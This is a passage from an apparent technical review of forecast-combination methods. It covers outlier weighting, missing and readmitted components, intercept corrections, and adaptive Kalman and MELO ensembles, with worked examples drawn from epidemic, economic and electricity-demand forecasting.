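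Such a check misses a component that starts from bad data, as in Ohio, because the component's forecast is consistent with the false spike. It also misses a bug in the growth rate, because the resulting forecast looks exactly like a correct forecast of a surge, as several false alarms for Florida and Texas did.

### Combining past performance with the current forecasts

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, use a forecaster's record to decide how far to distrust an outlier. They choose the weights that minimise

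$$f\Big(\sum_i w_i^2(q_i-\bar q)^2\Big)+\lambda\,\Phi(w),$$

where $\bar q$ is the mean forecast, $f$ is an increasing function such as the logarithm, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The first part penalises weight on forecasts far from the mean. The second penalises departures from prior weights $s_i$ based on past errors, for instance through $\Phi(w)=\sum_i(w_i-s_i)^2$. The number $\lambda$ balances the two, and the researchers set it by checking which value would have worked best in recent periods.

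The table applies this and the other rules to the two cases. For the combined rule, $f$ leaves its argument unchanged, $\lambda$ is 50,000, and the fifth component has a prior weight of 0.6 because of its strong record.

| Rule | Weight on faulty 1,000 | Combined forecast (outcome 108) | Weight on correct 384 | Combined forecast (outcome 384) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.20 | 286 | 0.20 | 163 |
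| Trimmed mean | 0 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Diversity term only | 0.27 | 346 | 0.27 | 181 |
| Distance from the mean only | 0.015 | 122 | 0.015 | 113 |
| Past record only | 0.60 | 643 | 0.60 | 273 |
| Distance and past record | 0.08 | 178 | 0.34 | 202 |

The distance term alone gives two forecasts equal weight. With five forecasts, it gives a single distant outlier about 1/65 of the weight however far away the outlier is, so the error it can cause has no upper limit. For example, a forecast of 10,000 would still add about 150 to the combination.

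Using both sources of information partly separates the cases, but only because the faulty forecast is further away. If admissions had doubled every week, the correct forecast of 1,600 would have received a weight of 0.04, less than the faulty forecast of 1,000. A good forecaster with no record would also get little weight. The logarithm reduces the penalty on extreme forecasts, and Su and colleagues recommend it when an outlier may reflect information that the others lack.

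In the first of two tests, Su and colleagues combined up to 50 teams' forecasts of 154 Walmart sales series from a 2020 forecasting competition. Their method had 2 to 6 percent lower error than the simple average at every pool size. With 15 teams, the gain was 4.5 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the best method based on past errors alone, while trimming did slightly worse than the simple average. A regression with unrestricted weights had 2.7 times the simple average's error because it had almost as many coefficients as past observations.

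The second test used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025. The table shows the change in error relative to the simple average, where negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | GDP growth | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past and current forecasts | −4.1% | −5.7% | −2.5% |
| Trimmed mean | −0.1% | −0.9% | −0.2% |
| Inverse past error variance | +0.3% | −4.2% | +3.7% |

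Forecasters join and leave this survey, which may be why weights based only on past errors did worse than the simple average for two of the three series. The results are averaged over 25 years, including the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, so they cannot show how the method behaved in the few quarters when forecasters failed.

Su and colleagues also prove that, as the number of forecasters grows, the method's error shrinks as fast as the simple average's. The proof assumes that all forecasts are independent draws from one distribution centred on the expected outcome. When only one forecaster correctly predicts a surge, the group's forecasts are centred on the wrong value, so the guarantee no longer applies.

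### Following the forecaster the others move towards

Distance from the group on a single day is weak evidence of whether a forecaster is right, but later movements can add evidence. The Pioneer Detection Method gives more weight to a forecaster when the others move towards that forecaster's estimate. Vansteenberghe (2025), in *Insurance Supervision under Climate Change*, designed the method for a supervisor who pools insurers' estimates of how heavy the tail of their losses is. The supervisor cannot score these estimates because the true value never becomes known.

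The method has three steps. It checks whether the gap between forecaster $i$ and the average of the others has shrunk since the last round. It then checks whether the others did more of the moving. If both are true, the forecaster's score is

$$\frac{|\varphi_{-i}|}{|\varphi_{-i}|+|\varphi_i|},$$

where $\varphi_i$ and $\varphi_{-i}$ are the angles at which the forecaster's estimate and the others' average moved. Otherwise the score is zero. The scores determine the weights, and if nobody qualifies the supervisor can keep the previous ones.

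Vansteenberghe ran 100,000 simulations of five insurers learning a new tail value after a sudden shift. In the first round where Vansteenberghe's method could be used, the simple average's error was 6.6 times the method's, and the median's was 2.5 times. Seven rounds later, the ratios had fallen to 1.2 and 1.1. With normally distributed data, the simple average's error was 42 percent lower than the method's at first and 5 percent lower by the last round. When the estimates were log-transformed, the simple average's error was 26 to 41 percent lower from the third round on, although Vansteenberghe describes the method as robust to this transformation.

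The method suits the insurance problem because all the insurers are learning the same fixed value, so if the others move towards one insurer, that insurer has probably learned it first. But epidemic forecasters can converge on a mistake. Forecasts from slower models keep moving towards those of a trend-following model until the data turn, so the method could give that model most of the weight just before a peak.

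In the second hard case, the result depends on which forecasts the combiner compares. A week later, admissions are 140, and the four cautious components raise their forecasts by 40 percent. If the combiner compares successive four-week-ahead forecasts, the growth model has moved from 384 to 538, its gap from the others' average has widened from about 277 to 387, and it scores zero. If it compares successive forecasts for the same date, the growth model is still at 384 while the others' average has moved from about 108 to 151. The growth model gets all the weight, three weeks before anyone can score its original forecast.

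The method handles the faulty forecast badly. In the week the bug appears, every gap widens, so no component qualifies and the faulty one keeps its previous weight. If its forecast then stays at 1,000 and the others' average rises by a single patient, the gap shrinks, although only the others have moved. Because the score depends on which components moved and not on how much of the gap closed, the faulty component gets all the weight and the combined forecast is 1,000. Vansteenberghe advises cleaning noisy data first, which would help only if it also removed the faulty forecast.

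The rule could simply require the other forecasts to close at least a tenth of the gap. In the surge they closed 16 percent in one week, so the growth model would still qualify. The faulty forecast would not qualify even in a real surge, because the same rise would close only 5 percent of its much larger gap. Adding the check on one-week-ahead forecasts would remove the faulty component on the first day. These figures come from one constructed example, and a trial on archived forecasts is needed to measure how often real forecasts move towards one that turns out to be wrong.

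## Removing, replacing and readmitting a component

When an alarm goes off or a team's file doesn't arrive by the deadline, the combiner still has to publish a forecast. It can drop the affected component and scale up the other weights, switch to a fallback such as the simple average or the last observed value, repair the component or its data, or ask a person to decide.

Component forecasts are often missing even when no model has failed. In the US Hub's first three months, the ensemble contained between 6 and 20 models, and fewer in some places. *Ensemble Forecasts of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the U.S.* (Ray, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2020) reports that 49 of 2,561 possible ensemble forecasts had fewer than two models. The Hub weighted all models equally at the time, so it needed no rule for reassigning a missing model's weight. Ray and colleagues warned that any weighting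 by past performance would have to handle models that were new, changed or covered different places.

### How rescaling gives one component control

The usual rule, which the US Hub followed, sets a missing component's weight to zero and divides the other weights by their sum. Suppose components A and B each have a weight of 0.3, and C and D each have 0.2. If B and D submit no forecast, A's weight rises to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and C's to 0.4. A then has twice the weight that a cap of 0.3 allows, and the weighted median equals A's forecast regardless of what C forecasts.

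Applying the cap again after rescaling doesn't help here, because two weights of at most 0.3 can't add up to 1. A cap of 0.3 needs at least four components. With fewer, the combiner needs another rule, and the table compares some candidates. In the table, A is broken and forecasts 2,000 admissions, C forecasts 1,050, the last count was 900, and 1,000 patients arrive.

| Rule | Weights | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
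|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale in proportion | A 0.6, C 0.4 | 1,620 | 2,000 |
| Simple average of those present | A 0.5, C 0.5 | 1,525 | 1,050 |
| Give the missing weight to the last observed value | A 0.3, C 0.2, last value 0.5 | 1,260 | 900 |
| Last observed value only | Last value 1 | 900 | 900 |

The equally weighted median looks good partly by luck. With two forecasts, the definition gives the lower one, so the median would have been A if A had been too low. Software that averages the two middle forecasts would return 1,525. Using the last observed value protects best against the broken component. But if A is right and 2,000 patients arrive, the third rule's mean is 740 too low, compared with 380 for plain rescaling.

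Recalculating the weights from scratch often gives almost the same weights as rescaling the old ones. In *A Multi-Scheme Ensemble Using Coopetitive Soft-Gating With Application to Power Forecasting*, Gensler and Sick (2018) forecast the output of European wind farms by running several power models on several weather forecasts. Each weight depends on how accurate a model has been overall, in similar weather and at that lead time. The ensemble calculates its weights from whichever forecasts are available, so it still works if a weather forecast fails to arrive, although Gensler and Sick present this as a property of the design and did not test it by withholding forecasts. Losing one weather forecast barely changes the ratio between the weights on the others. If the two remaining forecasts had weights of 0.3 and 0.2, their new weights would be about 0.6 and 0.4, as they would be after rescaling.

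Their work also suggests a replacement for a late forecast. Energy forecasters often combine forecasts of the same hour issued at different times, and the component's previous forecast for that date can fill the gap. Last week's two-week-ahead forecast can serve as this week's one-week-ahead forecast, but the longest horizon has no earlier forecast to use. This doesn't help if the component is broken, since its previous forecast may be faulty too.

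### Missing forecasts in Europe

Absences can do considerable harm, as they did in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. About half of its models covered only a few countries, so in many places rescaling gave all the weight to a few of the ten selected models, and the trained ensembles did worse than the equally weighted median.

One repair is to choose the best models separately in each country. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, using 52 weekly forecast dates in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France. Each week they picked the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the previous four weeks and combined them with equal weights or with weights based on the inverse of their scores. They compared the result with the median of all available models.

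Averaged over the five countries, the relative WIS usually stayed close to 1. Selection did worse more often for deaths than for cases, and the only clear, consistent gain was for cases in Poland, which may be due to chance. Results were less favourable in countries with fewer models. Choosing models locally therefore seems to avoid most of the damage, but these results give no reason to prefer the trained ensemble to the plain median.

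Becker and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes with the number of components by taking the median of every eligible subset of models. Accuracy improved most between two and four components. With few exceptions, medians of four or more models beat a baseline that repeats the last observed value. Dropping one suspect model from a pool of ten should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, while dropping one from a pool of three can reduce it a lot. With fewer than four models left, the median may not beat the baseline. Becker and colleagues recommend collecting about four to six models and taking their unweighted median.

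### Judging a component only when it takes part

Online learning theorists have a method for combining components that forecast only some of the time, which are called sleeping or specialised experts. For example, some models are built for winter or public holidays and make no forecasts at other times. Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012) reviewed and extended the method in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, partly using data from the French electricity company EDF. The method measures regret against a component only over the rounds in which that component made a forecast.

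Let $E_t$ be the set of components present in round $t$. Each component in $E_t$ gets the new weight

$$w_{i,t+1}=w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}\;\frac{\sum_{j\in E_t}w_{j,t}}{\sum_{j\in E_t}w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{j,t}}},$$

and every absent component keeps its old weight. The fraction holds the total weight of the components present constant, so they only exchange weight among themselves. In the example above, let A have a loss of 1 and C a loss of 0 while B and D are away, with a learning rate $\eta$ of 1. A's weight drops from 0.3 to 0.18, C's rises from 0.2 to 0.32, and B and D stay at 0.3 and 0.2. If the combiner instead counted each absence as a loss of zero, B's weight would rise to 0.37 as a reward for sending nothing.

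The regret bound is the same as for exponential weights with every component present, which is 7.7 for ten components, 52 weeks and losses between 0 and 1. This bound is almost uninformative for a component that forecast in only eight of those weeks, because its regret could not exceed 8 anyway. Rescaling also remains a hazard with this method. The combiner still divides the weights of the components present by their sum to make the forecast, so a cap has to apply at that step.

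Devaine and colleagues tested the method on three years of Slovakian electricity consumption between 11:00 and 12:00, with 35 components forecasting one day ahead. With the learning rate that was best in hindsight, a version of the method had an error 3 percent lower than the best fixed weighting. Choosing the rate from past data preserved that performance.

Their data also show why raw averages mislead when forecasts are missing. The best single component had a root mean squared error of 30.4 megawatts. The best sequence of components with up to ten switches had an error of 32.1, although the option to switch should not increase the error. The sequence had to forecast every day, whereas some components with good averages had no forecasts for days when every available component did badly.

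The US Hub dealt with this problem by comparing models in pairs. Suppose model X has losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5 over four weeks, and model Y has a loss of 1.2 in each of the first three weeks and skips the fourth. Y's average loss of 1.2 looks better than X's 2.0, but over the three weeks they share, Y's loss is 1.2 times X's. Ray and colleagues calculated this ratio for every pair of models, took the geometric mean of each model's ratios and divided it by the baseline's.

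Neither method penalises absence. A model that crashes whenever cases surge keeps its weight between surges, and that weight passes to the other models during each surge, when forecasts are most needed. Becker and colleagues found that absences in Europe were not entirely random, since models forecasting deaths with worse recent scores were slightly more likely to drop out the following week.

A component can be partly included in a combination. In *Online Aggregation of Unbounded Losses Using Shifting Experts with Confidence* (2018), each component has a confidence level between 0 and 1. Graded confidence beat the on/off version in a test on electricity load one hour ahead. The test used 37 components, 32 of which specialised in particular seasons, times of day and types of day.

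### Repairing an input: GDPNow and gold

Dropping a component also discards whatever it gets right, so repair is worth trying when the fault has a known cause. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow is a good example, although it is a single model rather than a combination. It estimates US economic growth in the current quarter and updates the estimate as new data arrive.

On 28 February 2025, GDPNow's estimate for the first quarter fell to −1.5 percent, from +2.3 percent a week earlier. Pendered (2025) explains that the model treated all of January's surge in imports as a drag on growth, although much of it was gold that owners were moving into US vaults in anticipation of tariffs. Gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January, and this increase accounted for 60 percent of the increase in the goods trade deficit.

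Pat Higgins, the economist who developed the model, removed gold from its trade calculations within a week, and the bank published both versions from 6 March. On 24 April the original version estimated growth at −2.5 percent and the repaired version at −0.4 percent, according to investingLive's *Atlanta GDPNow growth estimate adjusted for exports and imports of gold* (2025). The first official estimate showed a slight contraction, and the repaired version became the standard one on 30 April.

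A combiner that dropped GDPNow as an outlier in March would have lost useful information. The Atlanta Fed (2025) attributes the model's large gap below professional forecasters to gold and a weaker outlook for a few parts of GDP. Even without gold, the model's estimate was a slight contraction, while the April consensus of professional forecasters was still for growth of less than 1 percent. This was only one quarter, but the gap that remained without gold was in the right direction.

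The bank could not simply remove gold from the early trade report, which comes out about a week before the full one, because that report lumps gold bars together with other industrial supplies. It decided to ignore that category in the early report and use the rest. It also made the change permanent, because a faulty input can distort a forecast again when it returns to normal. If gold imports had then fallen to zero, the old version would have overstated second-quarter growth.

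Health agencies can correct shared data before outside teams use them, or ask a team for a new file, but they can't rewrite the teams' models.

### When a person decides

Anecdotal reports and data from outside the US government led Higgins to strongly suspect that gold was the cause before the official figures confirmed it. An automatic check on the forecasts would have detected only a sudden drop. People's judgment adds most when they know something that isn't in the scores, such as a tariff deadline, a change in how a state counts deaths or a team's message that its code was faulty.

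Without such knowledge, a person looking at a chart of forecasts can make the same mistake as an outlier rule and delete the one model that has caught a surge. The US Hub's team removed outliers by hand until it adopted the median. Before the switch, one bad forecast carried a lot of weight, because each model made up 17 percent of a simple average of six.

Manual removal is also hard to evaluate. A combiner can test a fixed rule by rerunning it on past data, but cannot rerun a person's decisions, especially if nobody recorded the reasons. Keeping the removed forecasts and scoring them later at least shows how often the person was right.

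### Letting a component back in

If a team has fixed the bug that caused a failure, the bad scores come from software that is no longer in use. In the earlier three-component example, A's one-week-ahead forecasts return to normal in week 3, but with a 12-week window A doesn't regain its old weight of 0.79 until week 15. Deleting the three bad scores restores that weight at once. Ray and colleagues suggest a similar correction for bad data, leaving out of the training set any forecasts of values that were later heavily revised. Bad scores from a model that overshot a peak should stay, because they are evidence of how well it will forecast the next peak.

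When the cause of a failure is unknown, the combiner has to wait for good scores before readmitting the component, so it must keep collecting and scoring the component's forecasts while the component is excluded. If removal and readmission share a single threshold, a borderline component is repeatedly removed and readmitted. The table compares two rules for a component whose loss is between 1.1 and 2.2 times the median loss of the others. The first rule excludes the component whenever the ratio is above 2.0. The second removes it when the ratio is above 2.0 and readmits it only when the ratio is below 1.2.

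| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss ratio | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| One threshold | In | Out | In | Out | In | Out | In | In |
| Two thresholds | In | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | In |

If the component has a weight of 0.3 and forecasts 500 more admissions than the average of the others, each removal or readmission moves the weighted mean by 150, which readers could mistake for a change in the epidemic. Using one threshold for both removal and re-entry causes six such jumps, and separate thresholds reduce this to two. A re-entry threshold below 1 would be too strict, because a component that had recovered only to average accuracy would never return.

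A component's past scores can be misleading even if they are all correct, because the model may have changed since. The New York Fed stopped publishing its GDP estimate in September 2021, when the pandemic caused difficulties for its model, and relaunched it with a revised formula in September 2023. Restoring the estimate's 2021 weight would mean weighting the new model by the old model's performance.

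Methods for sleeping experts differ in the weight they give a returning component. Under the rule described above, a component returns with the weight it had when it left, which suits a winter model or a team that missed a deadline. Devaine and colleagues also adapted fixed share to absences. Their version gives a departing component's weight to those still present and only a small share of the total to a component that returns, which suits a rewritten model. With four components and a 5 percent share, the returning component restarts at 1.25 percent. If it then beats the other three by 0.5 a week and the learning rate is 1, it needs about five scored forecasts to get back to one quarter. For four-week-ahead forecasts, that takes until the eighth week after its return, so a model readmitted at the start of a wave may regain its influence only near the peak.

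## When all the components fail together

Removing a failed component helps only if a better one is left. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, electricity use dropped within days, and nearly all the models trained on earlier years overestimated it. In such cases, the combiner has to adjust the forecasts themselves as well as the weights.

### The limit of reweighting

If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the weighted mean always satisfies

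$$\min_m q_m \;\le\; \sum_m w_m q_m \;\le\; \max_m q_m .$$

If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, a weighted average cannot be lower than the lowest component forecast, because replacing every forecast with the lowest one can only reduce the average. Suppose three components forecast 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 admissions, and 700 patients are admitted. Equal weights give a forecast that is 400 too high, and even putting all the weight on the first component gives one that is 300 too high. Weighted medians, trimmed means, fixed share and removing components after an alarm also give forecasts between the lowest and highest component forecasts. A linear pool has a similar limit, because it gives zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability under every component.

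Adding a component that errs in the opposite direction widens the range of forecasts the combination can produce. Suppose the actual value is 700 and the forecasts of three components average 1,100. If a fourth component forecasts 500, a weight of two thirds on it and one third on the average of the others gives 700. Without such a component, the combiner has to correct the combined forecast, drop the restrictions on the weights, or use components that update themselves.

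### Adding back the recent error

Economists call the simplest repair an intercept correction. Let $e_t$ be the latest known error of the combined forecast, here the outcome minus the forecast. The corrected forecast is

$$f^{\text{corrected}}_{t+1}=f_{t+1}+\gamma\,e_t ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of the error to carry forward. In the example, the simple average was 1,100 and the outcome was 700, so $e_t$ is −400. If the components repeat their forecasts, the result for the next week depends on whether the drop lasts.

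| Correction | Next forecast | Error if 700 arrive again | Error if 1,100 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 400 too high | 0 |
| Half ($\gamma=0.5$) | 900 | 200 too high | 200 too low |
| Full ($\gamma=1$) | 700 | 0 | 400 too low |

Intercept correction suits models whose forecasts keep returning to an outdated average. *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008) studies a model of the UK money supply that failed in this way after 1984, when banks could begin to pay interest on current accounts. The demand for money shifted, but the model's forecasts kept converging on the old relationship. Intercept corrections reduced the bias but doubled the variance of the forecast errors.

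The doubling follows from the formula. If nothing has changed and successive errors have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the correction multiplies the error variance by

$$1+\gamma^2-2\gamma\rho .$$

When errors are independent, a full correction doubles the expected squared error and a half correction raises it by 25%. A half correction lowers it only when the error correlation $\rho$ is above 0.25, and a full correction only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. With a lasting shift and otherwise independent errors, a full correction lowers the expected squared error once the shift exceeds the typical error, and a half correction does so once it exceeds about 0.58 times the typical error.

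### What a one-off shock costs

Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, propose correcting each combined forecast by about half of the previous one's error. They start from the 1953 airline data that Bates and Granger used in 1969 to show the value of combining. Averaging two forecasts of passenger miles lowered the mean squared error from 188, for the better of the two, to 150. The average's errors had a month-to-month correlation of about 0.54, and correcting for half of the previous month's error lowered the mean squared error further, to 103.

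Both models forecast too high every month from September to December, so no weights could have removed the error, but the correction cut it by 30 to 61 percent each month. But in April the average was 20 too low, so the correction raised the May forecast by 10. The April error did not persist, and the correction increased the May miss from 3 to 13.

A much larger shock can outweigh decades of gains. Liu and Vasnev applied the half correction to the average forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to mid-2025. For unemployment one quarter ahead, it lowered the root mean squared error by 14 percent when they excluded 2020–2022, but raised it by 16 percent when they included those years. The pandemic errors were so large that carrying half of them into the next quarter added more error than the correction had removed in all the other years.

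Those gains also depend on knowing the current quarter's error, which isn't available when the survey goes out. With the latest error that was available, the best correction lowered the unemployment error by only 1 percent and brought almost no gain for economic growth, industrial production or inflation. Using the survey's own estimate of the current quarter in place of the outcome gave a gain of 5 percent for unemployment.

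Delays matter even more for epidemic forecasts four weeks ahead, which take a month to score. The errors also change sign at a peak, as they did in the US case forecasts that Lopez and colleagues studied. If the components are 300 too low before a peak and 300 too high after it, a correction that adds the full 300 makes the first forecasts after the peak 600 too high.

A forecaster can distinguish a one-off shock from a lasting change by waiting for several errors in a row, but the first errors then go uncorrected. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, take a run of growing errors with the same sign as evidence that a trend has changed. They first correct the forecasts one at a time, then replace the corrections with a model of the new path.

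### Keeping the uncorrected forecast

The combiner can also treat the corrected and uncorrected forecasts as competing components. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) combined a forecast that could not be retrained with two corrected versions of it, one fitted once on old data and the other continually updated from new errors. It then assigned exponential weights to the three forecasts, using only losses already known.

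Their tests support keeping the uncorrected forecast in the combination. On standard benchmark data, adding the average of the last 200 known errors never improved the forecast and raised the mean squared error by more than 13 percent on average. In 28 tests, the three-way combination was at most 0.15 percent worse than the uncorrected forecast and up to 11.5 percent better. It also improved the official day-ahead forecast of electricity demand in all seven European zones, by between almost nothing and 57 percent. Corrections used alone raised the error by up to 102 percent where the official forecast was already accurate.

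Data revisions can also cause a shared failure. When Kim and colleagues trained the corrections on provisional demand figures and scored them on the final ones, only four of the seven zones improved. All the corrected forecasts had picked up the bias in the provisional figures. Training on the final figures restored the gain in all seven zones, even with a 30-day delay.

Adding a constant moves a forecast's quantiles up or down but leaves its intervals as narrow as before. Kim and colleagues therefore widened the intervals after a miss and narrowed them after a hit. This scored better than a fixed width in every electricity zone.

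### Updating the components: the French lockdown

A Kalman filter puts a similar correction inside a component. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, started from the kind of model that the electricity company EDF uses, which adds up separate effects of temperature, time of year, recent demand and so on. Its average error is normally about 1 percent, but it was around 5 percent in the first weeks of lockdown. The researchers gave each effect an adjustable multiplier $\theta$, and the filter updates the multipliers after every outcome:

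$$\hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t+K_t\,(y_t-\hat y_t).$$

The gain $K_t$ depends on how uncertain the multipliers are compared with the noise in the data. In the simplest case, where the filter tracks only a level with variance $P$ and the data have noise variance $\sigma^2$, the gain is $P/(P+\sigma^2)$. If $P$ is 0.05 and $\sigma^2$ is 1, an error of −400 lowers the level by about 19. If $P$ rises to 1, the same error lowers it by 200, as a half intercept correction would. Obst and colleagues therefore greatly increased the filter's uncertainty on the day lockdown began, a date that someone had to supply.

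The table gives root mean squared errors in megawatts (MW) for half-hourly demand. The combinations used MLpol, a weighting rule explained below.

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1,085 | 2,961 | 1,753 |
| Kalman filter | 979 | 2,351 | 1,002 |
| Kalman filter, lockdown date supplied | – | 1,902 | 854 |
| Adjustment learned from Italy | – | 2,364 | 2,713 |
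| Every day treated as a Saturday | 6,425 | 3,970 | 4,616 |
| Combination without Saturday model | 1,005 | 2,014 | 745 |
| Combination with Saturday model | 1,005 | 1,636 | 766 |

The Saturday model had the largest error of any component in the first month, yet adding it cut the combination's error by 19 percent. It forecast too low while the others forecast too high, so including it brought the outcome back within the range of the component forecasts. Obst and colleagues included it because demand during lockdown looked like that of a normal Saturday. In the second period, when the other components had adapted, it made the combination slightly worse.

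Italy had locked down a week before France, so the Italian adjustment could correct the French forecasts before there were any French errors to learn from. It applied the change in the Italian model's coefficients to the French model. Over the first two days its error was 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter that was given the lockdown date. Its error later became the larger of the two because Italian demand recovered sooner. *postshock* (2026) provides software for similar adjustments, which use "donor" series instead of the series' own recent errors.

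Updating each model separately takes a lot of work when there are many local series. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* (2023) reuses a limited number of Kalman-adapted models across many French local series and combines their forecasts. The combined forecasts also compared well with those of ordinary individual models, especially during the first lockdown.

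### MELO: regressions with a moving intercept

In *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) tested MELO, a method that needs neither a lockdown date nor retrained components. They used it to forecast French national electricity demand one day ahead. They trained seven components on data from 2012 to 2018 and did not retrain them. One repeats the previous day's value. The others are a linear regression, an additive model like EDF's, two models built from decision trees and two neural networks. The test ran for 746 days, from 1 January 2019 to 15 January 2021, including the 56-day lockdown.

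Each day, MELO first makes 16 corrected forecasts. Each comes from a regression of past outcomes on the seven components' past forecasts, with an intercept. The regression chooses the intercept $a$ and coefficients $b_m$ that minimise

$$\sum_{s<t}\lambda^{\,t-1-s}\Big(y_s-a-\sum_m b_m q_{m,s}\Big)^2,$$

plus a small penalty that keeps the calculation stable. The coefficients can be negative and need not add up to 1, so a corrected forecast can leave the components' range. In the earlier example, coefficients of one third and an intercept of −400 give 700. The 16 regressions differ only in the forgetting factor $\lambda$. Fifteen values run from 0.95 to 0.9998, which corresponds to memories of 20 to 5,000 days, and the last is 1, which forgets nothing.

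MELO then combines the 16 corrected forecasts with the seven raw ones, using MLpol. For each candidate $j$, MLpol keeps a running total of how much the combined forecast would have gained by moving towards it:

$$G_{j}=2\sum_{s<t}(y_s-f_s)(c_{j,s}-f_s),\qquad
w_{j}=\frac{\max(G_{j},0)}{\sum_i \max(G_{i},0)} .$$

Here $f_s$ is the combined forecast for day $s$, $y_s$ is the outcome, $c_{j,s}$ is candidate $j$'s forecast, and $w_j$ is its weight for day $t$. A term is positive if the candidate was on the same side of the combined forecast as the outcome. Candidates with a negative total get no weight, and if no total is positive, all get equal weights. MLpol has no learning rate to set and has a regret bound against the best candidate.

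Suppose three raw forecasts of 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 and one corrected forecast of 800 start with equal weights. The combined forecast is 1,025, and the outcome is 700. The totals are 16,250, −48,750 and −113,750 for the raw forecasts and 146,250 for the corrected one. The new weights are therefore 0.1 on the forecast of 1,000 and 0.9 on the corrected forecast. If the forecasts stay the same, the next combination is 820.

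The table gives root mean squared errors in MW for daily demand, so they are not comparable with the half-hourly figures above.

| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown (249 days) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single component overall | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| MLpol on the seven raw forecasts | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| MLpol on the 16 corrected forecasts | 654 | 1,074 | 584 | 673 |
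| MELO (raw and corrected) | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

Reweighting the raw forecasts gave a lower lockdown error than the best single component, the previous day's value, which had an error of 2,626 MW. But the combined error was about 3.6 times as large as before lockdown. Adding more raw components wouldn't have fixed this. When Wang and colleagues tested every possible subset of the seven, the lockdown error levelled off at around 2,400 MW as the subsets grew. MELO cut the lockdown error by 56 percent and the overall error by 35 percent, although its lockdown error was still 74 percent higher than before lockdown.

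The raw forecasts remain available as a fallback when no correction is needed. They lowered the error from 654 to 623 MW before lockdown but raised it by 12 MW during lockdown. Overall, they lowered it by 17 MW, which could be due to chance. The corrections account for nearly all of the measured gain.

The best memory differed greatly between periods. The table shows the errors of single regressions, without MLpol.

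| Forgetting factor | Approximate memory in days | Before lockdown | Lockdown | After lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.950 | 20 | 738 | 1,038 | 696 |
| 0.977 | 44 | 711 | 999 | 659 |
| 0.9990 | 1,032 | 656 | 1,204 | 580 |
| 0.9997 | 3,367 | 663 | 1,368 | 574 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 737 | 3,212 | 879 |

Before lockdown, the best memory was about 1,000 days. It fell to about 44 days during lockdown and rose to about 3,400 days afterwards. With no forgetting, the regression did as badly in lockdown as the uncorrected additive model. Choosing the best forgetting factor for each period with hindsight would have given an overall error of 663 MW, slightly worse than MELO's. During lockdown, MLpol put 44 percent of the weight on corrections with memories below 100 days, and the share of the weight on the trained components and the linear regression fell from 41 to 2 percent.

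The comparison favours MELO in one respect, because the components never learned from data after 2018. But daily updating alone would not have been enough. TabICL, a pretrained neural network that received all the data up to the previous day, still had a lockdown error of 2,944 MW. Giving it an index of government restrictions reduced this to 1,133 MW. When Wang and colleagues added this forecast to MELO as an eighth component, MELO did better still, with an error of 896 MW in lockdown and 602 MW overall. All the methods used actual temperatures instead of forecasts, so their errors in real use would be larger.

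### Filters that set their own speed

A single Kalman filter can estimate how fast its coefficients should change, instead of running 16 memories side by side. Wang and colleagues tested three such filters on the seven components' forecasts. VIKING continually re-estimates how much the coefficients drift. VBAKF re-estimates the uncertainty of the coefficients and the noise in the data. IMM runs five filters with fixed speeds and mixes them by their estimated probabilities. The researchers tuned all three on 2018 data and used MLpol to combine the filters' output with the raw forecasts.

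| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown | After lockdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELO | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |
| VIKING | 634 | 1,185 | 600 | 681 |
| IMM | 637 | 1,277 | 649 | 709 |
| VBAKF | 665 | 1,227 | 665 | 723 |

MELO's overall error was 4 to 9 percent lower, and resampling the test days suggests that this was not due to chance. The 56 lockdown days alone were too few to distinguish the methods. Reweighting the raw forecasts gave an error of 2,453 MW, and each of the three filters cut that by about half, so allowing some correction mattered much more than the choice of method.

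IMM did react to the break, raising the probability on its middle speed from 20 percent on 14 March to 57 percent on 18 March. It still did worse than MELO. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because IMM gave MLpol one blended forecast, whereas MELO gave it a separate forecast for each memory.

### Where correction adds little

Wang and colleagues also tested MELO on weather-station temperatures and food-delivery times, where it lowered the error by only 0.30 and 0.24 percent compared with MLpol on the raw forecasts. The average correlations between the components' errors were 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.43 for French electricity. Wang and colleagues conclude that large gains need both changing conditions and components that make different errors, and suggest expecting little gain when the correlation is above 0.95.

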